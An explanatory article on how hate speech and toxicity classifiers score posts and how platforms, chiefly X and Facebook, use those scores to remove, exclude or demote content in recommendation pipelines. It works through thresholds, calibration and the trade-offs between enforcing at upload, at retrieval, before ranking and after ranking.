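# Hate speech classifiers in recommender systems: how filtering changes what users see

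## How a feed is assembled and how a classifier scores a post

A hate speech classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether a post attacks people for a protected trait, such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Social media platforms run these classifiers on users' posts and delete some of the flagged posts (removal). They leave others up but keep them out of recommended feeds (exclusion) or rank them lower in those feeds (demotion). Exclusion and demotion work through the recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts in each user's feed. Both are hard to notice from outside because the post is still on the platform and the reach of ordinary posts varies widely anyway.

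Much of the research on this kind of filtering measures toxicity, which is broader than hate speech and includes any rude or disrespectful language. Researchers have usually measured it with Perspective, a free classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

### From upload to screen

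Suppose a user posts "Whoever drew up the new bus timetable is an idiot." *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides the process of building a feed into moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. In moderation, the platform removes posts that break its rules, but it leaves this one up.

Candidate generation, also called retrieval, narrows the remaining pool to a few hundred or a few thousand posts that could plausibly interest a particular user. On a large platform, that pool can contain billions of items. Retrieval has to be fast, so it uses little computation and does not analyse any post in depth. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a lightweight model that selects about 500 posts from the friends, groups and pages a user follows. A separate system supplies posts from accounts the user does not follow. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations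 AI system*, this system starts from a portion of the public posts on Facebook and leaves out those that violate the Community Standards or the Recommendation Guidelines. Facebook can therefore host a post that it will not recommend.

Ranking gives every candidate a score for that user and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest. On most platforms the score mainly reflects predicted engagement, meaning likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Facebook's models estimate, among other things, how long the user will look at a post and whether the user will like or share it. In the traditional design, the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

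score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The code that X has published contains a sum of this form, with negative weights for predicted blocks, mutes and reports.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect ranking. A like counts 1, a share 5 and a reply 10. One user has a 0.4% chance of liking the timetable complaint, a 0.1% chance of sharing it and a 0.3% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.004 + 0.005 + 0.030 = 0.039. The same user has a 1.5% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 0.1% chance of sharing it and a 0.05% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.015 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.025. The complaint ranks above the photo, although the user is almost four times as likely to like the photo. The score gives friendly and angry replies the same weight.

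The probabilities come from records of how similar users engaged with similar posts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. A new post has no such record, so at first the system relies more on its content. Content features include simple ones, such as language, and increasingly judgements about the post, such as the likelihood that it is hate speech. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. Predictions for any one person are therefore weak, but across millions of users the predictions are accurate enough to determine which posts spread.

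In re-ranking, the platform adjusts the order for other purposes, such as avoiding several videos in a row. The user starts at the top of the list and usually stops well before the end.

Engagement is a poor guide to whether a post does harm. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more on average with borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it. Zuckerberg called this pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues dispute that description and argue that recommender systems encourage the pattern by rewarding authors who shape their posts to attract engagement. On either account, ranking by predicted engagement alone will tend to favour borderline posts, so a platform that wants fewer of them in feeds needs another signal.

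### How a classifier arrives at a score

Classifiers supply that signal. To train one, developers collect a large number of comments, ask people to label them, and adjust the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. One example of such labeled data is Jigsaw's Civil Comments dataset, which contains about two million comments from news sites. Between three and ten people rated a typical comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The toxicity label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, according to the dataset description in Hugging Face's *Civil Comments*. For example, if seven out of ten raters called a comment toxic, its label is 0.7.

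Perspective itself was trained on a larger, private collection. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe how they rebuilt the model. They first trained it on web pages and on about 4.6 billion messages and comments, blanking out short stretches of text for the model to restore. This stage needs no labels and exposes the model to how people write online in many languages. They then trained it on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. The model reads raw bytes and has no fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings, emoji and words that people disguise to get past filters. Its main output is a single number between 0 and 1.

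The training method explains why developers read this number as a share of readers. Lees and colleagues used a standard penalty for wrong predictions, cross-entropy. If a share *y* of raters called a comment toxic and the model's output is *p*, the penalty is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *y*. A model that had learned its task perfectly would return 0.7 for a comment that seven readers in ten would call toxic. Jigsaw describes the score in the same way, as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. So the number is meant to express how widely readers would agree, and says little about how bad the text is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

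Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines the toxicity that raters are supposed to recognise as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that tends to drive people out of a conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions to raters were looser than this definition, since a comment could count as toxic for its rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone.

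Hartmann and colleagues also deny that the score corresponds to agreement among annotators. They write that, according to Jigsaw's documentation, the scores are normalised against a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, which is unlike any real comment section. This is a good reason not to read a score of 0.7 as meaning that 70% of readers would find the text toxic. But the normalisation doesn't change the order of the scores, so a text that scores 0.7 is still more likely to strike readers as toxic than one that scores 0.4.

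Comparisons over time are less reliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Researchers used a later version to rescore the same sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set. About 10,000 sentences moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, reducing the number that counted as toxic by 49%.

Readers also differ in what they consider toxic, and a single score averages over those differences. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

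### Rude, hateful or against the rules

Toxicity, hate speech and rule-breaking overlap, but each can occur without the others. The timetable complaint is rude, and many raters would call it toxic. But it doesn't attack anyone for a protected trait, so it is not hate speech, and most platforms would allow it.

A post can be courteous and contain no insult but still be hate speech. One example is a post that reads, "With the greatest respect to everyone, I believe Muslim families should not be permitted to live in our town." It calls for excluding people because of their religion, and a platform whose rules cover such calls would have grounds to remove it.

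A third user writes, "A man on the tram called my sister a [slur] this morning and nobody said a word," spelling out the ethnic slur. The user is condemning the attack, so the post is not hateful, and it is not a violation under rules that allow people to quote slurs to report or criticise them. But it contains one of the words most strongly associated with hate speech.

Rule-breaking content is anything a platform's rules prohibit, including spam and other material with no hostile language. Platforms and legal systems also define hate speech differently, so a post can count as hateful on one service and not on another.

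Perspective has had trouble with both polite attacks and quoted slurs. In an early test, MIT Technology Review found that a misspelled call to gas Jews scored 29%, but only 7% with "please" and "thank you" added. "Hitler was an anti-Semite" scored 70%, while a flat denial of the Holocaust scored 21%. Jigsaw has since replaced that model, but Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective labels counter-speech as hateful and misses hate that depends on background knowledge. One cause is that the model receives a short text with no information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before, and scores only the first 501 characters.

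Perspective offers a separate score for "identity attack", which researchers sometimes use as a stand-in for hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues report that it performs very poorly on hate speech in realistic conditions, though still better than the academic models tested against it. An experiment that lowers a feed's average toxicity score therefore doesn't show that users see less hate speech.

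### Counting a classifier's errors

To turn scores into decisions, a platform must pick a threshold and act on posts that score at or above it. Every post then falls into one of four groups. The table shows an invented example of 100 posts, 10 of which careful human reviewers judged hateful.

| | Classifier flags the post | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
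| Not hateful | 4 (false positives) | 86 (true negatives) | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, like the report from the tram. A false negative is a hateful post that it misses, like the courteous one about Muslim families. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

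Precision depends heavily on how rare hate speech is. If the same classifier, with the same error rates, scores 10,000 posts of which only 100 are hateful, it still finds 80 of the hateful ones. It also still flags 4 in every 90 harmless posts, or 440 of the 9,900. Precision falls from 67% to 15% (80 out of 520), and most of the authors whose posts the platform now holds back have done nothing wrong. Precision measured on a test set with a lot of hate speech can therefore be much higher than precision on a real feed. Error rates can also differ between groups of authors, which an overall figure doesn't show.

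### Classifiers in use in 2026

Perspective is still running in early December, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because demand for a standalone product has fallen as AI has improved. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the *New York Times* built it into their comment systems.

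Detoxify is the existing alternative most similar to Perspective. It is an open model trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. As with Perspective, the company can change the underlying model, and outside users cannot keep using the old one.

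The largest platforms also train their own classifiers, but outsiders know much less about these. In 2020, Facebook described a system called the Reinforcement Integrity Optimizer, which used results from the live platform to guide the training of its hate speech classifiers, including the choice of training examples. Developers ordinarily train a classifier on a fixed set of labelled posts and hope that it does as well on the live platform.

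A newer approach gives a language model a written policy and a post, and asks whether the post violates the policy. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two such models, and anyone can download them. The operator writes the policy in ordinary language. It might define hate speech, list the protected traits and exempt posts that quote a slur to condemn it. The probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes" can serve as a score, to which the operator applies a threshold as before. The operator can change the definition by editing the policy, whereas an older classifier would need new labels and new training. Discourse, which makes forum software, already points people who ask about Perspective to a language-model feature that each community can adapt to its needs.

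Hartmann and colleagues consider it an improvement that the definition is now explicit. They add that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that operators track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. Two platforms can run the same model on the same post and get different scores because their policies differ by a sentence.

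## Where the classifier acts in the recommendation pipeline

"Upstream" filtering can mean scoring a post early, soon after its author publishes it, or acting on the score early, before the post reaches the ranking stage. A platform can do one without the other. X scores new posts before they enter anyone's feed, but its published code drops flagged posts only after ranking them.

The point of enforcement is the stage at which a platform acts on a classifier's score. It affects how much the platform knows about the reader, how quickly a corrected score takes effect and whether enough posts remain to fill the screen. X is the best-documented case because it is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X's filters enforce its rules on spam,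 violence, abuse and hateful conduct, so the rest of this section covers rule-breaking content in general, rather than hate speech alone or toxicity.

### When the platform scores a post

It takes the least computation to score each post once and store the result as a label that later stages can look up. In 2023, Twitter (now X) reported roughly 500 million new tweets and about 5 billion runs of its feed pipeline a day, with each run ranking about 1,500 candidates. Scoring every tweet once would take 500 million classifier runs a day, while scoring every candidate in every pipeline run would take 7.5 trillion, or 15,000 times as many. Each pipeline run already used 220 seconds of processor time, which Twitter spread over enough processors to finish in under 1.5 seconds on average.

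According to dicemanorama's guide to the May 2026 code, X runs every new post through a service called Grox before the post enters the ranking pool. Grox uses models that process both text and images to classify the post by topic and check it for spam and safety violations.

An early score is based on little context. The reply "Send them back" is advice about a refund under a photo of badly made shoes, but a call to expel people under a photo of refugee families. A classifier that receives the whole thread may be able to tell the two apart, but at upload it still lacks later evidence, such as user reports or further replies that make an allusion clear.

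Platforms can score a post more than once. *Demoted, but not labelled*, onyxdigital's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, found that X does this when it looks for coordinated spam in replies. When a new reply arrives, the system gives a language model the thread post by post, and the model can flag earlier replies as well as the new one. A reply that passed at first can therefore receive a label later because of what other accounts wrote underneath it.

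To save computation, X skips this step for any thread whose first author has fewer than 1,000 followers, and the code records the reason as "low_blast_radius". As onyxdigital points out, this is defensible engineering because it directs computation to threads with larger audiences, but it leaves small accounts with less protection from the replies they receive. The code concerns spam, but a hate speech classifier that reread whole threads would face the same computational demands.

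### Four points of enforcement

Once a post has a label, the platform can act on it at upload, at retrieval, before ranking or after ranking. The platform has more context at each later point.

| Point of enforcement | Checks needed | Context available | When a changed label takes effect | Risk of a short feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At upload | One per post | The post, its author and, for a reply, the thread so far | Only if the platform goes back to the post | None |
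| At retrieval | One per post, repeated when the label changes | Also replies and reports since upload | When the platform next updates the pool | Low |
| Before ranking | Hundreds or thousands per request | Also who is reading, whom they follow and where they are | At the next request | Low |
| After ranking | A few dozen per request | Also which posts would appear together | At the next request | High |

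Enforcement at upload affects all readers equally. If the classifier wrongly blocks a post reporting a slur heard on the tram, even the author's friends never see it. The platform also has to choose between making authors wait for a slow, accurate model and publishing immediately using a faster, less accurate one. Enforcement at this stage is therefore best suited to clear violations that the platform would remove anyway.

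A platform can filter at retrieval by leaving flagged posts out of the pool it draws candidates from, as Facebook does with posts from accounts a user does not follow. Retrieval then returns its full number of candidates, all of them eligible, and the ranking model does not score posts that nobody will see. But because one pool serves many users, the platform cannot easily make the decision depend on who is reading. A reviewer's correction to a label also has no effect until the platform updates the pool.

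Checking candidates before ranking lets the system take account of the reader's country, settings and followed accounts, because by then it is building a feed for one person. However, a request with 2,000 candidates needs 2,000 checks, and if the rules depend on the reader, the system cannot simply reuse another reader's results.

Filtering after ranking might require checking only 50 posts. It also catches any post whose label changed during ranking. However, the work of ranking each dropped post is wasted, and removing the post leaves a gap in the feed.

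Platforms can filter at more than one of these points. A platform could sensibly remove the clearest violations at upload, exclude borderline posts from the retrieval pool, and check posts again late in the pipeline for new labels and against rules that depend on the reader.

### X's pipeline in 2026

X published the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish it again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Larger releases followed on 15 May and 13 August.

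For each request, the system gathers candidates from two sources. One, called Thunder, holds recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix, searches posts from across the platform for ones that resemble what the user has engaged with. Ten filters then run before any scoring for engagement. In the description that X published with the May code, they remove:

- duplicates, repeated reposts and posts whose basic data failed to load
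- posts that are too old
- the user's own posts
- posts that the user has already seen or that the system has recently served
- posts from authors the user has blocked or muted
- posts that contain words the user has muted
- paid content to which the user has no access

Most of these are quick checks against a list or a date. None of them tests for abuse or hate, except indirectly, when a post contains a word the user has muted.

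The system then ranks the remaining candidates and selects those with the highest scores. Up to this point, the published pipeline has no direct penalty for hate speech. A hateful post scores lower mainly if the ranking model predicts that this particular user will block, mute or report its author. The model is unlikely to predict this for a user who tends to like such posts.

The visibility filter acts only after the system has selected posts. The system sends those posts to a separate service, which looks up their safety labels and applies X's rules. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, the service can allow a post, put it behind a warning the user can tap through, or drop it. The evaluation ends at the first rule that requires a drop. Dropping a post can also remove the conversation that depends on it, so a reply that rebuts a hateful post may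 disappear too.

Onyxdigital found that the record for each label in this system has fields for the countries and viewers it applies to, an expiry date and an experiment. X could use the country field to hide a hateful post only in countries whose law prohibits it. The code that onyxdigital read does not show how often X fills in these fields.

A post that passes X's visibility filter can still change position in the feed because of its content. By default, the system divides these posts into those that are safe to show beside advertising and those that are not, then arranges the feed so that advertisements appear only next to safe posts. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, this reordering happens after ranking has finished.

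Twitter's 2023 code also filtered last, but it left more of the checks until that stage. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (mjtsai, 2023) quotes the company's description of the pipeline, which fetched candidates, ranked them and then removed tweets from blocked users, sexual or otherwise "NSFW" content and tweets the user had already seen. By 2026 X had moved the checks for blocked authors and seen posts ahead of the ranking model and left the safety check at the end. X has not explained the change, but one likely reason is to save computation. The 2023 ranking model had about 48 million parameters, whereas the 2026 design adapts the architecture of Grok-1, a large language model, so discarding candidates early saves more. The same reasoning would apply to hateful posts if the system could look up their labels with little enough computation.

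### When the filter leaves a feed short

A filter that acts after ranking needs spare posts. The August code selects 50 posts for each request and shows 35. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the 15 extra posts as replacements for posts that the visibility filter drops.

Suppose the filter drops 20% of the posts selected for one user. That leaves 40, which is enough. A second user follows bitter political quarrels, and the filter drops 60% of the posts selected for that user. Only 20 are left, so the feed is 15 posts short. In general, to show *k* posts when the filter drops a share *f*, the system has to select about

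*n* = *k* / (1 − *f*)

posts. For 35 posts this gives 44 at a drop rate of 20% and 88 at a drop rate of 60%. A selection of 50 is enough, on average, up to a drop rate of 30%.

Some feeds will be shorter than average because the number of dropped posts varies between requests. If the filter drops each post with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, about 3% of requests will end up with fewer than 35 posts. At a probability of 30%, about 43% will. Real drops are unlikely to be independent, because posts about the same quarrel tend to break the same rules. At the 20% drop rate, this clustering raises the share of short feeds above 3%.

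One way for the platform to fill the gap is to continue down the ranked list, which for the second user means checking about 38 more posts to find 15 that pass. The replacements rank lower than the posts they replace, so heavy filtering also gives this user a feed with lower predicted engagement. X's code keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes so that refreshing the feed does not trigger the whole process again. A similar store could supply replacements with little extra computation, though the published analysis describes its use only for refreshes.

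The platform can also select more posts for everyone from the start, but this adds checks to millions of requests that do not need them. It can instead show a shorter feed. This takes no extra computing, but a platform that earns money from time spent in the feed has a reason to avoid it.

Filtering before ranking largely avoids the risk of running out of items. If 60% of 2,000 candidates carry a label that rules them out, 800 remain for 35 places. For a typical user, filtering after ranking with a small reserve of extra items works well and takes less computation, but it works worst for users whose candidates include the most abusive material. The choice between the two designs therefore depends partly on which users the platform prioritizes.

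### Stricter rules for accounts the user does not follow

X applies two sets of visibility rules to the same feed. According to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the January code requested one safety level for posts from followed accounts and a stricter one, TimelineHomeRecommendations, for all other posts. A followed author's post gets the milder rules even if the system found it while searching for new material. By August, following an author removed 26 checks, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

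Some of the additional checks use classifiers that X has tuned for high recall, which means more false positives. The reasoning is that wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less harm, because the user did not ask for it and will not miss it. Hiding a post from a followed account withholds something the user chose to receive. Under such rules, the report from the tram might reach all of its author's followers and nobody else.

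X sets the same boundary in its public policy, *Our approach to recommendations*. The company tries to keep several kinds of permitted or undecided content out of recommendations, including content that is "marginally abusive" under its policies on abuse and hateful conduct, and content that automated systems have flagged as a possible violation but no human has reviewed. X acknowledges that some of these flags may be errors. Under this policy, a classifier's flag is enough to limit a post's reach while a human decision on removal is pending.

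The policy also covers whole accounts. X tries not to recommend accounts that recently broke its rules or that have hateful imagery in their profiles. This means X can stop recommending a user's holiday photos to strangers because of something else the user posted.

YouTube and TikTok, like Facebook, host some material that they limit in recommendations. YouTube announced in 2019 that it would recommend borderline videos less often while leaving them up. TikTok lets some videos stay on the service but excludes them from its For You feed. This exclusion has more effect on TikTok than it would on X, because TikTok's main feed consists largely of videos from accounts the user does not follow.

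The two-level system does little to reduce exposure among people who follow a hateful account, because they continue to see its posts under the milder rules. According to Twitter, posts from followed accounts made up half of the For You feed on average in 2023, so rules that apply only to strangers' posts would have covered about half of the feed.

The stricter rules for strangers' posts also use up more of the reserve when a user follows few accounts. Suppose, with invented rates, that the filter drops 10% of posts from followed accounts and 40% of posts from strangers. A user whose 50 selected posts include 40 from followed accounts loses 4 of those and 4 of the other 10, which leaves 42. A new user who follows few people might have 10 posts from followed accounts and 40 from strangers. That user loses 1 and 16, which leaves 33, two fewer than the 35 the feed needs.

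### What the published code leaves out

The January release showed where X dropped posts but very little about why. Codepointer noted that it did not include the visibility service that decided on the safety labels. In May, X added code for the Grox classifiers. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the code X had published before, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and it included much of the visibility system.

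X still withholds the parts that define a violation. Several of its classifiers are language models that follow written instructions, which X left out to make the system harder to game, according to a comment in the code. An anonymous guide to the August code, *What's missing*, adds that some rule files are absent and that X replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99. An outsider can therefore trace the point at which X would drop a hateful post, but cannot tell which posts its model would classify as hateful or how severe a post has to be for X to drop it.

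Twitter made a similar choice in 2023, saying it had held back code that could compromise users' safety and privacy or weaken its defences against bad actors. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, the political scientist Solomon Messing called the published code highly redacted and incomplete, but reported seeing no sign that it was fake.

The worry about gaming is partly justified for hate speech, since people who know the exact instructions can test wordings until one passes. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that this doesn't justify secrecy in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and design their systems to resist it. X could also publish error rates for its classifiers without revealing any instructions. Outsiders would learn more about the effect on users from those figures than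 from the order of the filters.

In August X also began testing a tool that lets users download the labels on their own posts and accounts. X first offered it to a random group of eligible accounts at least a year old, according to Social Media Today. But labels don't record every loss of reach. In the code for ranking replies, onyxdigital found that government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score are exempt from one spam label but not from the ranking score of zero that goes with it. Unless the tool also reports ranking scores, such an account could lose its place in a thread without the download showing it.

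### Notifications, search and comment threads

A filter in the For You feed has no effect on posts that reach users by another route, such as notifications. In the version of X's older code available in September 2025, a separate service with two ranking models of its own recommended posts by notification. A post that the feed's filter would have dropped could still appear on a user's phone unless the notification service also ran a check.

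X's policy lists each place where a post that is ineligible for recommendation should not appear: the Home timeline of people who do not follow its author, the top section of replies, the "For you" tab of Explore and push notifications. The rules can differ between these places. A feed shows dozens of posts and the user can scroll past any of them, whereas a notification puts a single post on a locked screen, often without the conversation around it. The platform also has no fixed number of notifications to fill, so it can send none. Both are reasons to set a stricter threshold for notifications than for feeds.

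Users' own filters have similar gaps. Muted words on X apply only to notifications and the Home timeline, according to X, so a user who has muted a slur can still see it in search results. The optional quality filter for notifications does not apply to accounts that the user follows or has recently interacted with, so it would not catch abuse from them.

Search raises a different problem because the user has asked for something specific. A person who searches for a slur may want to enjoy hateful posts, but may equally be a journalist, a researcher or the target of a campaign collecting evidence. If most matching posts are hateful, a filter can leave almost nothing, and the system cannot fill the page with unrelated posts. X's list of places where ineligible posts may not appear does not mention search.

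Platforms cannot replace hidden replies in a comment thread with posts from elsewhere. If the filter hides six of a thread's ten replies, four remain. Platforms therefore have good reason to reorder or collapse replies before hiding them completely. Under its policy, X keeps ineligible posts out of the top section of replies but leaves them lower in the thread.

X also scores some replies with a model that the main feed does not use. In the August code, according to onyxdigital, a language model rates replies from zero to three, and a zero triggers a label unless the author is exempt. The model covers threads where the original author or the person receiving the reply has more than 15,000 followers. It is meant to limit spam, and onyxdigital's account does not show how well it handles hate speech. Replies matter more than the feed for abuse aimed at a particular person, because the target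 reads them in the thread or in notifications, where the For You filter does not apply.

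## Turning a score into exclusion or demotion

Once a classifier has scored a post, the platform has to decide which action to take and how high the score must be before it acts. Both decisions depend on how serious a mistake would be.

### Five actions and what they cost

Besides removal, exclusion and demotion, platforms use two milder measures. A warning cover hides a post behind a notice or a blur until the viewer taps it. A user-set filter hides posts only from people who have chosen to avoid them, as X's muted words do. The table lists the downside of each action when the post is harmless.

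| Action | Cost to the author | Cost to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Loses the post and all its readers, and may face penalties on the account | Cannot find the post anywhere on the platform |
| Exclusion | Loses everyone who would have come across the post in a recommended feed | Has to know about the post to find it |
| Demotion | Loses some readers, often without knowing it | Sees the post later, or not at all after scrolling for a short time |
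| Warning cover | Loses readers who do not tap, and appears to have posted something offensive | Has to tap once |
| User-set filter | Loses only readers who chose the filter | Has to find the setting, and may miss posts worth reading |

If the post is hateful, the action is meant to reduce the number of people who read it. A warning cover protects only the people who leave it in place, and a user-set filter protects only those who turn it on.

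Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* that users should make such choices when the material is sensitive but allowed. One of their sources is Does the Dog Die?, a website where people vote on whether a film contains any of 137 things that some viewers want to avoid. Voting works well for films, which stay the same for years and collect many votes. A new post has no votes, so a hate speech filter has to rely on a classifier from the start.

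### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the platform knows the probability *p* that a post breaks its hate speech rule. Acting on a harmless post has a cost, *c*_wrong, and failing to act on a hateful one has a cost, *c*_miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the platform acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*_wrong. If it leaves the post alone, the expected cost is *p* × *c*_miss. Acting is worthwhile when

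*p* × *c*_miss > (1 − *p*) × *c*_wrong,

which rearranges to

*p* > *c*_wrong / (*c*_wrong + *c*_miss).

If a wrongful action has a loss of 4 and a miss has a loss of 1, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the losses are swapped, it is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. For a post with a 0.6 probability of being hate speech, the first pair of losses gives an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for acting and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for leaving the post alone, so the platform should leave it. The second pair gives 0.4 for acting and 2.4 for leaving it, so the platform should act.

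The threshold depends only on the ratio between the harm from wrongly acting on a post and the harm from failing to act on hate speech. If a post's audience doubles and both harms double with it, the threshold stays the same. But if part of the harm from a wrongful action is fixed, such as a penalty on the author's account, the threshold falls as the audience grows.

The right threshold also differs between actions. For a warning cover, *c*_wrong is small because a reader can undo the mistake with a tap. *c*_miss is smaller too, because it should include only the harm that the cover would have prevented, and some readers will tap through to a hateful post. If a cover would prevent 0.5 units of harm and a mistaken cover does 0.25 units of harm, the threshold is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.33. A platform could therefore reasonably cover posts that score above 0.33 and remove only those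 above 0.95.

Nobody can measure precisely how much harm each error does. A wrongful exclusion harms the author and potential readers, while a miss harms the people under attack. The rule is still useful in reverse, because any threshold *t* implies that a wrongful action is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss. A platform that acts only at 0.95 or above treats one wrongful action as being as bad as 19 misses. User-set filters let people choose their own ratio. Someone who receives ethnic abuse every day might prefer a threshold of 0.2, and a journalist who covers extremism might prefer 0.8.

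### When a score is not a probability

The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 violate the hate speech policy. Raw scores are often miscalibrated, even when they rank posts sensibly.

One reason is that the classifier may estimate something other than the probability that a post breaks the rule. The complaint about the bus timetable could correctly get a toxicity score of 0.8 and still have almost no chance of breaking a rule against hate speech.

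A classifier's score can also overstate the probability that a post is hateful because hate speech is usually much rarer on the platform than in the training data. If a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the posts are hateful, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a post is hateful. In a feed where 1% of posts are hateful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. If nothing else differs, the same score now means odds of 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. A post in that feed would need a raw score of about 0.997 to have a true probability of 0.8.

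A platform can correct for this by checking its scores against human judgements. It takes a random sample of recent posts from each range of scores, has trained reviewers apply the written rule, and records the share of violations in each range. If reviewers judge 90 of 200 posts scored near 0.9 to be hateful, the platform treats a raw score of 0.9 as a probability of 0.45. As long as the share rises with the score, this correction keeps posts in the same order and changes only where the threshold falls.

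The correction goes out of date. After a terrorist attack, for instance, hateful posts about one religion and news reports that use the same words may both become much more common. A correction based on all posts can also be wrong for a particular language or dialect, so the platform has to check each one separately.

### A demotion example

Exclusion gives every post above the threshold the same treatment. Demotion can vary with the probability. One simple formula is

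new score = *s* × (1 − 0.5*p*),

where *s* is the ranking score and *p* is the calibrated probability that the post is hateful. A post that is certain to be hateful loses half its score, and a post with no chance of being hateful loses nothing.

Post A has a ranking score of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8, so its new score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Post B has a ranking score of 0.6 and a probability of 0.05, so its new score is 0.6 × 0.975 = 0.585. The table compares demotion with exclusion at two thresholds.

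| Policy | Post A | Post B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.9 | 0.6 | A ranks above B |
| Demotion | 0.54 | 0.585 | B ranks above A |
| Exclusion at 0.7 | Excluded | 0.6 | Only B appears |
| Exclusion at 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.6 | A ranks above B |

Under the threshold rule, excluding posts at 0.7 implies that a wrongful exclusion is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss, while a threshold of 0.85 implies about 5.7 times. Post A drops out at 0.7 but stays in first place at 0.85.

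Small errors in *p* matter less with demotion than with exclusion. If the classifier's estimate for post A rises from 0.69 to 0.71, exclusion at a threshold of 0.7 removes the post from the feed. Demotion lowers its ranking score from about 0.59 to 0.58, which moves it from just above post B to just below it.

The drawback is that demotion also affects posts well below any sensible threshold for exclusion. Suppose the post reporting a slur on the tram has a ranking score of 0.8 and the classifier wrongly gives it a probability of 0.6. Neither exclusion policy removes it, but demotion cuts its ranking score to 0.56, so it falls below post B.

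This formula also has a limited effect on very engaging posts. A post with a probability of 1 still ranks first if its original score is more than twice that of any other candidate. If all of a user's candidates have the same probability, their scores all fall by the same proportion and the order doesn't change. Demotion avoids the short feeds that exclusion can cause, but it is least effective for users whose candidates are nearly all abusive. A platform can combine the two by excluding posts above a high threshold and demoting the rest, or it can have a language model re-rank the feed directly.

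### Zuckerberg's case for demoting borderline content

Mark Zuckerberg made a well-known argument for demotion in November 2018, in a note called *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*. The note concerned sensationalist and provocative content in general, which is broader than either hate speech or toxicity. As Packt Hub reported, Zuckerberg called the pattern an "incentive problem". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

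- People engage more with posts as they come closer to breaking the rules, wherever the platform draws the line.
- The ranking system gives more distribution to posts that attract more engagement.
- A platform that only removes violations will therefore amplify the posts just below the line.

On this account, stricter rules would not solve the problem. If engagement rises steadily as posts become more provocative, the most engaging posts left after any removal are those closest to the new line. Zuckerberg's remedy was to reduce distribution as posts approach the line, so that people gain nothing by posting close to it. This requires a score for posts that no user has reported. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Facebook CEO regarding content governance & enforcement* (2018) reproduces extracts in which Zuckerberg describes proactive detection by AI as the most important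 improvement in enforcement.

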